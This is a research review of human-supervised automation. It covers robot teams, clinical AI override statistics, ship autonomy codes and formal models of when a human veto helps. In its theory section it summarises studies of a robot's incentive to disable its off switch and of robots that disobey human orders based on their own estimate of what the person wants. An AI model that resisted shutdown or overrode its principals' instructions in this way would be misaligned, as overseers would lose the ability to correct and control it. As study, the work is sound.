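# Human-guided automation: when a supervising person improves a robot's performance and corrects its recommendations

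## Guidance, override and the comparison that tests them

Human-guided automation is work that a machine does under the direction of a person who can overrule it. It suits tasks that the machine can mostly handle but that people don't want to leave entirely to it. In a hospital, a program may search head CT scans for bleeding, highlight suspect regions and attach a probability, while a radiologist or an emergency clinician makes the diagnosis. An engineer may send robots into a tunnel or a damaged power station and step in when one gets stuck. On a ship, an automatic navigation system may hold the course and turn to avoid other traffic, while the master (the officer in command) is responsible for the voyage.

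The supervisor, who directs the system and can overrule it, does two separate jobs in all three places. The first is guidance, which is input that shapes what the system does next, such as a goal, a hint or a point on a map. Guidance adds capability because a rescue operator may know which branch of a tunnel matters most, or a clinician may know about an operation that doesn't appear in the scan. The second is override, which means stopping the system's action or replacing its recommendation. An override is corrective if it replaces a wrong machine output with a right answer, and harmful if it does the reverse. Any supervisor who can make corrective overrides can also make harmful ones.

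Guidance and override call for different skills, so someone can be excellent at the first and poor at the second. Good guidance requires knowledge the machine lacks, while a good override requires noticing, often from little evidence, that the machine is wrong in a particular case. A single action may do both, as when an operator takes the controls of a stalled robot and drives it around an obstacle.

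### Supervisory control and the levels of autonomy

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. In the strict sense, a person programs a computer from time to time and receives information from it continually, while the computer runs the moment-to-moment loop of sensing and acting. A pilot is a supervisor when setting an altitude for the autopilot to hold, but not when flying by hand. *Automation*, a short essay by Sheridan, an MIT engineer who did much to define the field, divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Planning and programming are guidance. Intervening is override, and its quality depends on the earlier monitoring and diagnosis. This is a problem because watching a machine that usually works is dull. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described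 a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do."

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, define a robot's level of autonomy as the degree to which it makes its own decisions and acts on them. Levels range from teleoperation, where a person drives every movement from a distance, to full autonomy, where the robot controls everything. A scale that engineers drew up for undersea robots in 1978 has ten levels. Team CSIRO Data61, a group led by Australia's national science agency, gave its operator four levels in the Subterranean Challenge. In this contest, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, a single operator directed a team of robots through unknown tunnels and caves in search of objects such as backpacks and mannequins.

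An obstacle on one of the team's later test courses illustrates the levels. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) interviewed operators after each run for *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, and one described a narrow gap with a chair in it and more of the course beyond.

Under teleoperation, the operator watches the robot's camera feed and steers it past the chair with a hand controller. This is often the fastest way through if the radio link is good, but the operator loses track of the other robots in the meantime. With waypoints, the operator marks a spot on the far side of the gap, and the robot plans its own path and steers itself there. Under directed autonomy, the operator marks the region past the gap as a priority, and the robots, which bid against one another for tasks, settle which of them goes and how. Under full autonomy, the operator gives no guidance.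 On the run where the experimenters forbade any help, the robot got through the gap but then stopped exploring because its software generated no new task on the other side. The operator thought that driving it a little way past the chair, or setting a couple of waypoints, would have been enough to get it exploring again.

The robot lacked one piece of direction, which a person looking at the map could have supplied in seconds. A veto would have been useless there because the robot had done nothing that needed stopping.

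The team's design moved along this range as its software improved. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes early events in which the robots mostly followed waypoints that the operator had created. By the cave tests, the robots were dividing the work among themselves and the operator was adding guidance for the robots as a group.

A robot's level of autonomy can also change during a task. Researchers call it a takeover when control passes from the system to the person. In some designs, only the operator can trigger a switch. In the design that Chiou and colleagues tested, the software can also trigger one. It compares the robot's progress toward its goal with the speed an idealized planner would achieve, and if the shortfall persists, it switches control from the operator to the system or the reverse. In their trial with a physical robot, this led to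 conflict between the operator and the software over control.

Rescue and nuclear robots have been slow to move from teleoperation toward autonomy. In 2021, Chiou and colleagues attributed this to chaotic environments, decisions that need human judgment (such as whether a victim is alive) and industries' distrust of autonomy. After the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011, briefly trained plant workers in protective suits drove the robots manually for hours, even though the robots had autonomous functions.

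### Having authority and being able to use it

An override button gives a supervisor authority but doesn't ensure that they can use it in time, and much bad design comes from confusing the two. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They say that to intervene, a person must recognize that action is needed and have enough control to carry it out.

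*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) breaks the requirement into four conditions that must all hold at once. The supervisor needs causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough understanding of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A radiologist who may reject any output, but whose schedule leaves no time to look at the scan, has causal power but no epistemic access. A radiologist who has time to look but doesn't care to lacks the right intentions.

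*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reviews 129 studies of how long drivers take to brake, steer or press a button after an alert or a sudden hazard. Reported averages run from 0.87 seconds, when participants had to brake at a bright red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when they had a 60-second countdown. Drivers tend to take longer when they have more time to respond. They responded sooner when the alert was a sound or a vibration, when they had no device in their hands, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over successfully. Nearly all the measurements in the 129 studies come from simulators, and they record when the driver acted, which can be well before the driver understood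 what was happening on the road.

Ships usually allow more time, but a person can still have the authority to override the system without the ability to do so. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships, which has applied on a voluntary basis since July 1. According to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships*, the people who run such a ship, on board or ashore, should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions, and intervene or override. These provisions address ability. The master already has the authority, because under the code the master keeps overall responsibility even when not on the ship, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

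### The three-way comparison

Sheridan treated it as settled that some combination of people and automatic machines does better than either alone. That is an empirical claim, and testing it takes three measurements on the same task: the person alone, the unaided system (the machine running with no human direction or correction), and the guided system (machine and supervisor together). Subtracting the person's score from the guided score shows what the machine added. Subtracting the unaided score shows what the person added. When both differences are positive, researchers speak of complementarity, or sometimes synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it through losses, where a loss *L* measures the error over a set of cases with known answers:

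$$L_{\text{guided}} < \min(L_{\text{person}},\ L_{\text{unaided}})$$

Many studies compare the guided system only with the person working alone, which can be badly misleading. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalyzed seven clinical studies. In one, medical professionals from the University Hospital of Siena classified heartbeat patterns on electrocardiograms. They gave an answer, saw a program's answer, and then gave a final one. Their first answers were right 59 percent of the time and their final answers 66 percent. The program alone was right 70 percent of the time, so the partnership looks successful only if the program's own accuracy is left out.

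If the clinicians had copied the program on every case, they would have improved from 59 percent working alone to 70 percent, a larger gain than they actually achieved, while contributing nothing themselves.

The tallies in the reanalysis show where the missing four points went. Over 840 readings, the participants ended with the right answer 72 times when the program was wrong, and with the wrong answer 102 times when the program was right. The 72 corrective overrides were real contributions. The 102 harmful ones outweighed them, for a net loss of 30 readings. (The program was a simulation, so its 70 percent is no guide to real ECG software, but the arithmetic works the same way for any program.)

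Another of the seven studies found the opposite. Orthopedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays scored 79 percent alone, a real diagnostic program scored 78, and together they scored 88. This is complementarity by a wide margin, but the study included only seven doctors and twelve images, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond its own participants.

Results like the ECG one seem more typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The gain over the person alone was larger where the AI was better than the person, as one would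 expect if much of that gain came from the AI's own performance.

The 0.35 warrants some caution because the 171 results may differ systematically from the rest, and findings vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. The benchmark is also slightly unfair, because the better of two noisy scores, picked after the fact, tends to be a lucky one. Still, more than nine in ten results in this literature can't be used to tell whether the person helped, so the literature is a weak basis for assuming that the person did.

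Some guided systems do outperform both the person and the machine working alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on ordering stock, people working with a language model scored 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of the two alone, a gain of about 10 percent. The person working alone had help from a conventional ordering algorithm, and so did the language model. In any such comparison, "alone" means without the other partner but still with certain tools, so a study that gives the person poor tools makes any partnership look good.

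For some tasks, using a person alone isn't a realistic option. Robots are sent into collapsed buildings to keep people out, so Robinson and colleagues compared only guided and unaided robots. That comparison is enough to show whether the operator helps. But even in the unaided runs, a person at the base station confirmed each object the robots reported, because the detectors raised so many false alarms. The experiment therefore isolates the value of directing the robots' movements, which is narrower than the value of having a person there.

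Complementarity also has limits as a standard, and Ferrario and colleagues describe several. Nobody can compute it until the correct answers are known, so a clinician can't use it to decide whether to trust the output on the screen now. Because it is relative, a doctor and a program that both perform very badly can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It also ignores the resources a gain requires. A one-point gain that doubles the time per scan counts the same as a twenty-point gain that requires nothing extra.

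### Where the evidence comes from

Few studies measure all three conditions well, and the gaps differ by type of study. Theoretical work can identify exactly when a supervisor could improve performance, but only under assumptions about people that still need to be checked. Field experiments use real robots on real terrain, but they are small because they are expensive. Robinson and colleagues completed twelve controlled runs with two operators, both experts on the system being tested. In robot-learning experiments, a person's corrections become training data, so an improvement may come from having more data rather than from anything special about the corrections. People guiding computer searches in engineering, chess and mathematics have achieved some striking individual results, but the published cases are successes, so they reveal little about how often guidance wasted computing time.

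Laboratory studies of advice can include all three conditions and count every override, but they usually use short tasks with little at stake. Trials with patients have real stakes and random assignment, but they often don't test the system unaided, since few hospitals would let a machine treat people unsupervised. Records from hospitals, courts and shops cover years of ordinary work, but the staff choose which recommendations to override, and the records don't show what would have happened if they had accepted them. Ship simulators let researchers stage a near-collision safely, but the crews know they are not in danger. Accident reports cover real voyages but leave out those on which the master intervened in time to prevent an accident.

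## Theory: when a supervisor can raise performance

An off switch is roughly like a financial option, in that it gives the supervisor a right to stop something, which they need to use only when stopping helps. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a small game between a robot and a person. The robot has one proposed action, whose value to the person is an uncertain quantity *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch.

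If the robot acts at once, the expected result is E[*U*], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If it waits for a supervisor who never makes a mistake, good actions go ahead and bad ones score zero, so the expected result is E[max(*U*, 0)], which can't be lower than E[*U*]. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is strictly better than either acting or switching off whenever *U* could turn out positive or negative. The reason is that getting information before choosing doesn't lower the expected result, as long as getting it has no downside and the chooser can ignore it.

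"The Off-Switch Game" analyzes whether a robot that serves a person would have a reason to disable its off switch. The same calculations show when the person's veto improves the robot's performance.

### How good a veto has to be

Take an action worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3 (the numbers are only an illustration). Acting alone yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A faultless veto removes the losses and yields 7. A supervisor who is wrong 20 percent of the time in both directions lets through 80 percent of the good actions and 20 percent of the bad ones:

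$$0.8 \times 7 - 0.2 \times 6 = 4.4$$

That is still more than four times what the machine achieves alone. The advantage disappears only when the supervisor's error rate reaches 6/13, or about 46 percent, so almost anyone who does better than a coin flip would improve performance in this example. A coin flip would yield 0.5, because it blocks half of everything.

Now suppose engineers improve the machine, so that the good outcome has probability 0.95 and the bad one 0.05. The machine acting alone yields 8.5, and a faultless veto yields 9.5. The supervisor who errs 20 percent of the time yields 7.4, which is worse than having no supervisor, and the break-even error rate falls to about 9.5 percent. The supervisor is as skilled as before, but now has fewer bad actions to stop and more good ones to stop by mistake.

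The general rule is short. Write *G* for the expected gain from good actions (7 with the original machine) and *B* for the expected loss from bad ones (6). If the supervisor stops a share *c* of the bad actions and mistakenly stops a share *f* of the good ones, the veto improves on the machine acting alone when

$$cB > fG$$

A supervisor who stops 80 percent of the bad actions can also block up to 69 percent of the original machine's good actions before doing net harm, but only about 8 percent of the better machine's. As a machine improves, false alarms cancel more of the benefit of supervising it.

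The severity of bad outcomes matters as much as their frequency. If the rare bad action had a payoff of −200 instead of −20, the improved machine acting alone would average −0.5, and the same fallible supervisor would raise that to 5.6. This is a good reason to keep a person in charge of a ship or an operating theatre even when the equipment rarely fails.

Real people probably err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a curve for the probability that the person lets an action go ahead:

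$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

Here *β* measures how erratic the person is. At zero they make no mistakes, and as *β* grows their choices become closer to random. With *β* at 5, the person wrongly blocks the +10 action 12 percent of the time but wrongly allows the −20 action only 2 percent of the time. That supervisor would average about 6.1 with the original machine, well above 4.4. With the improved machine they would average 8.35, slightly below the 8.5 it would average unsupervised.

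For a robot whose uncertainty about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching off, comes to

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

The term *π′* is how sharply the person's willingness to let the action proceed rises with the action's value, and *C* is the event that the person reverses what the robot would otherwise have done. Supervision therefore improves performance when there is real doubt about the action and the person's decisions respond to its value. If their decisions are unrelated to its value, only the second term is left, and reversals only lower performance. The paper's example of a useless supervisor is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. There is little doubt about what the car should do, and the toddler's button presses carry almost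 no information about whether the car is doing it.

The game treats a veto as free and instantaneous, which it seldom is. Even a faultless supervisor adds only one point to the improved machine, so a check isn't worth making if the wages or delay outweigh that point. In the paper's calculations, a more uncertain robot had a stronger incentive to wait, but it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by building in extra doubt.

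### When the orders are wrong

A supervisor's guidance can be mistaken too. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at each step and can carry it out or do something else. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. The robot doesn't know the person's preferences at first and estimates them from the orders.

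Suppose a robot makes coffee, and someone who has ordered it without sugar a hundred times presses the sugar button. An obedient robot adds sugar, while a robot that has estimated the person's tastes may treat the press as a mistake. Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model of the person is correct, choosing the best action under its averaged estimate of the person's preferences never does worse in expectation than obeying. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person's orders are always optimal. The more erratic the orders, the more the robot can gain in the long run by relying on its estimate instead, although erratic orders also make the preferences slower to learn.

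The robot's advantage over an obedient one depends on how accurately it models the person's preferences. The model represents preferences as weights on a list of features, and the researchers simulated robots with the wrong list. Robots with extra features on their lists still outperformed obedient ones, and they erred toward obeying. Robots with features missing from their lists disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had followed orders. For example, if the coffee robot's list omits caffeine, the robot may treat an evening order for decaf as another mistake.

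The proposed safeguard is a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether some setting of its weights would make each one the best choice. If too many orders fail the check, its list of features is probably incomplete, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this recovered much of the loss from missing features. The people giving the orders were also simulated, with errors that followed the same kind of curve as in the off-switch game, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people's errors are less regular. For now, they advise erring on the side of obedience. A person's input is most useful when the machine's model is missing something, but the same gap makes it harder for the machine to judge that input.

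### Counting corrections

When a machine recommends instead of acting, the supervisor often has an answer of their own and must choose between the two. Campagner and colleagues classify these cases by whether the person's first answer, the program's answer and the final answer were each right, which gives eight patterns. The table shows how often each pattern occurred in two of their seven clinical data sets. In one, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with help from a simulated program. In the other, endoscopists diagnosed lesions in video clips of the colon and rectum with help from a real program.

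| First answer | Program | Final answer | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error stood | 82 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Person dropped a shared error | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Person kept a wrong answer | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Person took good advice | 46 | 827 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Person took bad advice | 21 | 540 |
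| Right | Wrong | Right | Person kept a right answer | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Person dropped a shared right answer | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | Shared right answer stood | 947 | 6,464 |

Write each pattern as three digits, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in the order of the table. The pattern 101 is then a corrective override in which the person kept a right answer against a wrong program, and 010 is a harmful override in which they kept a wrong answer against a right one. Campagner and colleagues say that Human Correction holds when the corrective pattern is more common:

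$$\Pr(101) > \Pr(010)$$

The counterpart condition, Algorithmic Correction, holds when people take good advice more often than bad, so that Pr(011) > Pr(100). The paper's Theorem 1 assumes Agreement, meaning that people never depart from an answer they share with the program. Under this assumption, the guided system beats both the person and the program exactly when both kinds of correction hold.

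The proof subtracts the probability that the program is right from the probability that the final answer is right. Cases where both are right cancel, and under Agreement the difference is Pr(101) − Pr(010). Human Correction therefore holds exactly when the final answer is more accurate than the program, and Algorithmic Correction holds exactly when it is more accurate than the person. Proposition 2 follows directly. When the program is more accurate than the person, which is often why someone bought it, a final answer more accurate than the program is also more accurate than the person, so Human Correction alone is enough to show that it is more accurate than both.

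Real clinicians do sometimes abandon an answer that the program shares. Theorem 4 allows for this. Let *D* be the net damage from such departures, which is Pr(110) minus Pr(001). The guided system then beats both the person and the program exactly when each kind of correction outweighs *D*:

$$\Pr(101) - \Pr(010) > D \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(011) - \Pr(100) > D$$

In the knee study, the radiologists kept a correct answer 202 times when the program was wrong and kept a wrong answer 238 times when the program was right, so Human Correction failed. Including the cases where they departed from an answer they shared with the program, they made 203 corrective overrides and 249 harmful ones. The net loss of 46 readings out of 1,548 lowered accuracy from the program's 80 percent to 77 percent, just above the 76 percent the radiologists scored alone.

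In the colorectal study, by contrast, endoscopists kept a right answer 954 times when the program was wrong, and kept a wrong answer only 251 times when the program was right. They also took the program's advice more often when it was right (827 times) than when it was wrong (540 times). The endoscopists scored 77 percent alone, the program scored 73 percent, and the two together scored 80 percent.

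These theorems are little more than tallies of outcomes, so they can't predict whether a partnership will work. A hospital has to count outcomes to learn whether Human Correction holds, and by then it already knows whether the partnership worked. But when the result is disappointing, the conditions identify the kind of mistake responsible.

### The dominance trap

Three of the seven data sets showed complementarity, and in those three the clinicians alone were about as accurate as the program or more accurate. In the other four, the program was better than the clinicians and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap." They suggest that a strong program makes people rely on it too much and stop correcting its errors.

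That explanation can be checked against their counts. The last two columns below, calculated from those counts, show how often clinicians kept their first answer when it conflicted with the program's.

| Task | Person alone | Program alone | Together | Kept a right answer | Kept a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
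| Bleeding risk (colonoscopy video) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Inflammatory lesions (capsule endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |
| Colitis activity (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| Colorectal lesions (video) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |

In the four failures, shown in the first four rows, clinicians kept a right answer against a wrong program 85 to 91 percent of the time, more often than in the successful colitis and colorectal studies. This suggests that the strong programs had not made the clinicians less willing to disagree. Their performance suffered because they also kept most of their wrong answers when the program was right.

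Comparing the bleeding and colitis tasks, which were parts of one large European study, suggests a simpler explanation. The clinicians judging bleeding risk were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, yet their partnership with the program failed, while the partnership on colitis narrowly succeeded. The program was right in 1,025 of the 1,510 disagreements about bleeding, but in only 519 of the 1,154 about colitis. When the program is usually right, a clinician's refusal to change their answer causes more errors. The same calculation applies to the improved machine in the veto example, and it doesn't depend on anyone changing their behavior.

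A strong program may still erode people's judgment, but these data can't show it. The studies differ in task, clinicians and program, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the program's accuracy. Five of the seven studies used simulated programs, whose mistakes may not resemble those of real software. Both studies that used real programs were among the successes.

### Information the machine lacks

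Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a person can improve an automated system's performance. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' judgments with statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave the standard example. Suppose a formula predicts very accurately whether a man will go to the movies this week. An observer who learns that the man has just broken his leg should overrule the formula, because the formula does not account for broken legs. This is true even if the observer is much worse than the formula at predicting ordinary trips.

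People tend to see broken-leg cases where there are none. Dawes, Faust and Meehl observed in a 1989 review, quoted on the website CogSci Summaries, that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" and would be more accurate overall if they relied on the formula alone. Broken-leg cases exist as long as the person is sometimes right when the machine is wrong, but Human Correction is much more demanding because it requires the real exceptions to outnumber the imagined ones.

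Giving the final answer to whichever party is surer can produce worse results than the least accurate party would achieve alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for parties who give calibrated probabilities for a yes-or-no question. Calibrated means that among the cases where a party gives a probability of 0.9, the answer is yes nine times in ten. A rule for combining the probabilities is "reliable" if it never does worse than the least accurate party. The theorem shows that any rule meeting even this weak requirement must, in effect, always defer to the same party, except where another party is completely certain.

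Following whichever party is more confident can produce worse results than either party alone, as a constructed example shows. A doctor and a program assess 200 patients, and each gives every patient a probability of illness of either 0.9 or 0.4. Both give 0.9 to 90 patients, all of whom are ill, and 0.4 to another 90, of whom 40 are ill. They disagree about the remaining 20, half in each direction, and none of the 20 is ill. Both parties are perfectly calibrated, and each alone classifies 150 patients correctly. Following the more confident party means calling all 20 disputed patients ill, so only 140 patients are classified correctly. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.65 for each disputed patient, which leads to the same 20 mistakes.

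Calibration fails here because it holds on average, while a rule for settling disagreements between the parties relies on it only in the cases where they disagree. In those cases a probability of 0.9 can be useless. But a calibrated party who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is right whatever anyone else thinks. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes, such as overlooking a broken leg. The guarantee requires the overriding party to be certain, so being 95 percent sure isn't enough.

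Two other conditions can allow a supervisor to raise performance. The first is that the person and the program err independently. In Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, a majority of jurors who err independently, and are right more often than not, outperforms any one of them. But nobody can guarantee that a person and a program err independently. The second is a record of how both parties' answers relate to the truth. Anyone who had kept such a record for the 200 patients would have noticed that the patient was healthy whenever the two parties disagreed, and could have classified 160 patients correctly, ten more than either party alone.

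The theorem concerns the worst case and covers only rules that use only the stated probabilities. A radiologist who looks at the scan again after a disagreement has more information than that. The theorem does count against a common design in which the program displays a probability and the person is expected to weigh it against their own hunch.

### Shared information and shared errors

New information can help a lot even when neither party is very accurate alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and a program each flag 70 percent of ill patients and 1 percent of healthy ones. A flag from either one raises a patient's chance of being ill to only 6.5 percent. If their evidence is independent, flags from both raise it to 83 percent.

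Now suppose both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray. The second flag adds nothing, so the chance stays at 6.5 percent, but a doctor who takes it as confirmation will still put the chance at 83 percent. Economists call this correlation neglect, and Amin and colleagues built a model of it. A person estimates some quantity, such as the size of a tumor, from background knowledge, their own evidence and the machine's estimate. Each has a precision (one divided by its variance), written *τ*₀ for the background knowledge, *τ*ₕ for the person's evidence and *τ*ₐ for the machine's estimate. The overlap *λ* is the fraction of the machine's information that the person already has.

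The person weights everything by its precision, as though nothing overlapped. Writing *T* for the sum of the three precisions, the expected squared errors are

$$L_{\text{person}} = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_h}, \qquad L_{\text{unaided}} = \frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_a}, \qquad L_{\text{guided}} = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_a}{T^2}$$

The last term is the penalty for overlap. The following examples set *τ*₀ and *τ*ₕ to 1, so a machine with precision 1 is exactly as well informed as the person. With an overlap of 0.45, the two together beat both the person and the machine as long as the machine's precision is below 1.55. With an overlap of 0.67, they beat both only when the machine's precision is between 0.68 and 1.10. A machine below that range makes the person perform worse than they would without it, even though it contributes some real information, and a machine above that range does better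 alone. When the overlap exceeds 0.75, the two together cannot beat both at any level of machine precision.

In this model, someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse by consulting the machine, so all the harm comes from double-counting. Amin and colleagues suggest training machines to predict what people miss, and designing interfaces or training people to reduce double-counting. They also argue that if people don't learn to use the advice better, a steadily improving machine will eventually perform best alone. However, the model assumes that the person makes only this one kind of mistake and knows exactly how precise each source is. The paper also doesn't measure the overlap in any real job, so we can't use it to place radiology or navigation on this scale.

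The two parties can also err on the same cases without sharing information, for instance because both find the same images hard. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive a threshold for the correlation between the two parties' errors, above which no rule that uses only their answers and confidence can beat the better party. They also combined the answers of people and image classifiers by formula, using 4,000 pairings of a person with a program. The combination beat the better party by an average of 4.2 percent when the correlation was below the threshold, but by only 0.3 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when it was above. Gains were also larger when one party's confidence was a much better guide to its accuracy than the other's. The formula for the threshold is exact only when both parties are barely better than chance, so the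 finding that highly correlated errors reduce the gain is more dependable than any particular cutoff.

Shared errors limit override because choosing between two answers can't help when both are wrong. In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) proves more generally that someone who only selects from the answers on offer can't outperform an ideal judge who always picks the better one. Doing better requires an answer that nobody proposed. If one party puts a tumor at 18 millimeters, the other at 26, and the truth is 22, averaging their estimates gives the correct size. Guidance can also add something new, as when an operator gives a stalled robot a waypoint that its own software would not have generated.

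The clinical counts show how far people can fall below that ceiling. A perfect chooser would have been right on 95 percent of the knee readings and 87 percent of the colorectal ones. The correlation between the person's errors and the program's, calculated from the same counts, was about 0.04 in the knee study and 0.36 in the colorectal study. In theory, the knee study was much more promising, but it was the one that failed. The radiologists and the program rarely made errors on the same readings, but the radiologists couldn't tell which of them was wrong.

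### What the models take as given

All of these models need a value for how well a supervisor tells good outputs from bad, and none of them predicts it. Across the seven clinical data sets, people kept a right answer when the program was wrong between 64 and 91 percent of the time, and kept a wrong answer when the program was right between 19 and 84 percent of the time. These ranges are too wide to give a sensible default. In the pooled experiments on people and AI, the combination did worse on average than the better partner alone. This suggests that the typical person's ability to tell good outputs from bad isn't good enough, but the experiments don't provide a value for a particular ship's officer or radiologist.

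The supervisor's error rate may also change as the machine improves. The veto example held it at 20 percent, but a real supervisor who sees one bad action in twenty, instead of six, gets less practice at recognizing them and may stop looking carefully. The remaining mistakes could also be more obvious and so easier to catch. The mathematics doesn't show which is more likely. Even where complementarity has been measured, it may not last. Ferrario and colleagues point out that little is known about whether it survives a software update or a change in how people use the system. To find out, researchers have to test real supervisors with machines that make mistakes, and count both the bad outputs the supervisors stop and the good ones they spoil.

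## Robots with and without an operator: field experiments and working fleets

Robinson and colleagues ran a version of this test outdoors, sending the same robots over the same ground with and without an operator directing them. Over three days at a CSIRO site in Brisbane, the team completed twelve 30-minute missions in six matched pairs. In the first mission of each pair, the operator could redirect the robots, set waypoints or drive them by hand. In the second, the operator sent the robots to a common starting point and after that could only watch and confirm the objects the robots reported.

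Each team had three or four robots, some on tracks and some on four legs. Each course held 16 objects, and a find counted only if the reported position was within five meters of the object. The researchers moved the fences, barrels and objects each day and barred the operators from walking the course beforehand.

| Measure, over six missions each | Guided | Unaided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
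| Objects found, of 96 | 90 | 81 | +11% |
| Ground covered (square meters) | 17,714 | 15,937 | +11% |
| Distance traveled (meters) | 9,455 | 8,324 | +14% |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s | 38 s sooner |
| Emergency stops | 2 | 3 | 1 fewer |

These percentages are relative to the unaided result. Robinson and colleagues report slightly smaller ones because they divide by the average of the two conditions.

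### Where the gain came from

Most of the extra ground came from one pair, missions 5 and 6, in which a narrow gap stalled the unaided team but the guided team got past it with the operator's help. In the other five pairs, the two teams covered similar amounts of ground. One of those pairs, missions 7 and 8, used the same course as missions 5 and 6, so luck may partly explain why only one of the two unaided teams got stuck there.

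The guided teams' extra objects are harder to explain. Missions 1 and 2 both ended with 15 objects, and missions 11 and 12 both ended with all 16, so the nine-object difference arose in the other four pairs. In mission 8, which was unaided, the operator classified two objects after time ran out, and counting them would shrink the difference to seven. At least one of the guided teams' 90 points came from an operator correcting an imprecise detection, which the rules for unaided missions didn't allow. The paper's tally of which team missed which objects doesn't add up to the totals, so we can't tell from it how many objects teams missed because of the narrow gap.

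In some pairs, the teams differed more in speed than in final score. The guided team in mission 1 reached its fifteenth object eleven and a half minutes sooner than the unaided team in mission 2, which could matter a great deal to someone under rubble. But in the last pair, the unaided team found all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the guided team.

The operators achieved these results while driving robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission. Directed autonomy took up about 70 percent of mission time. (The paper gives the share of teleoperation as 7.6 percent in one place and 1.25 percent in another. Two minutes of a thirty-minute mission is about 7 percent.) The operators took the controls mostly to save time or get a robot through difficult terrain. One explained that a robot slows down while the software plans a path, whereas a person can drive it at full speed.

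### What the operator's help cost

Both operators reported significantly more mental demand, time pressure and effort in the guided missions. They also took longer to respond when a robot detected an object. On average, they looked at the image after 1 minute 43 seconds, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds in the unaided missions, and then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to report the object, compared with 31 seconds. In a real rescue, an operator busy steering one robot could be slow to see another robot's picture of a survivor.

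The order of the missions may explain some of that delay. The guided mission always came first, so when the unaided mission began, the operator had already seen many of the objects and knew where they were.

The operators became less sure that the robots needed them. After watching an unaided mission, one said the lesson was to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene." Another admitted that he had wanted to intervene more often during mission 5, possibly because robot trouble had put him in a bad mood. In an earlier cave run, outside the experiment, operators who didn't trust the software took control from it, and the robots rolled over and were damaged.

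The study is weak evidence about safety. Robinson and colleagues calculate that guidance cut emergency stops per hour of robot time by 34 percent, but there were only five stops, two with guidance and three without, which is as even as a split of five can be. A safety observer also followed every robot in both conditions and could stop it, so even the unaided robots had a person close by.

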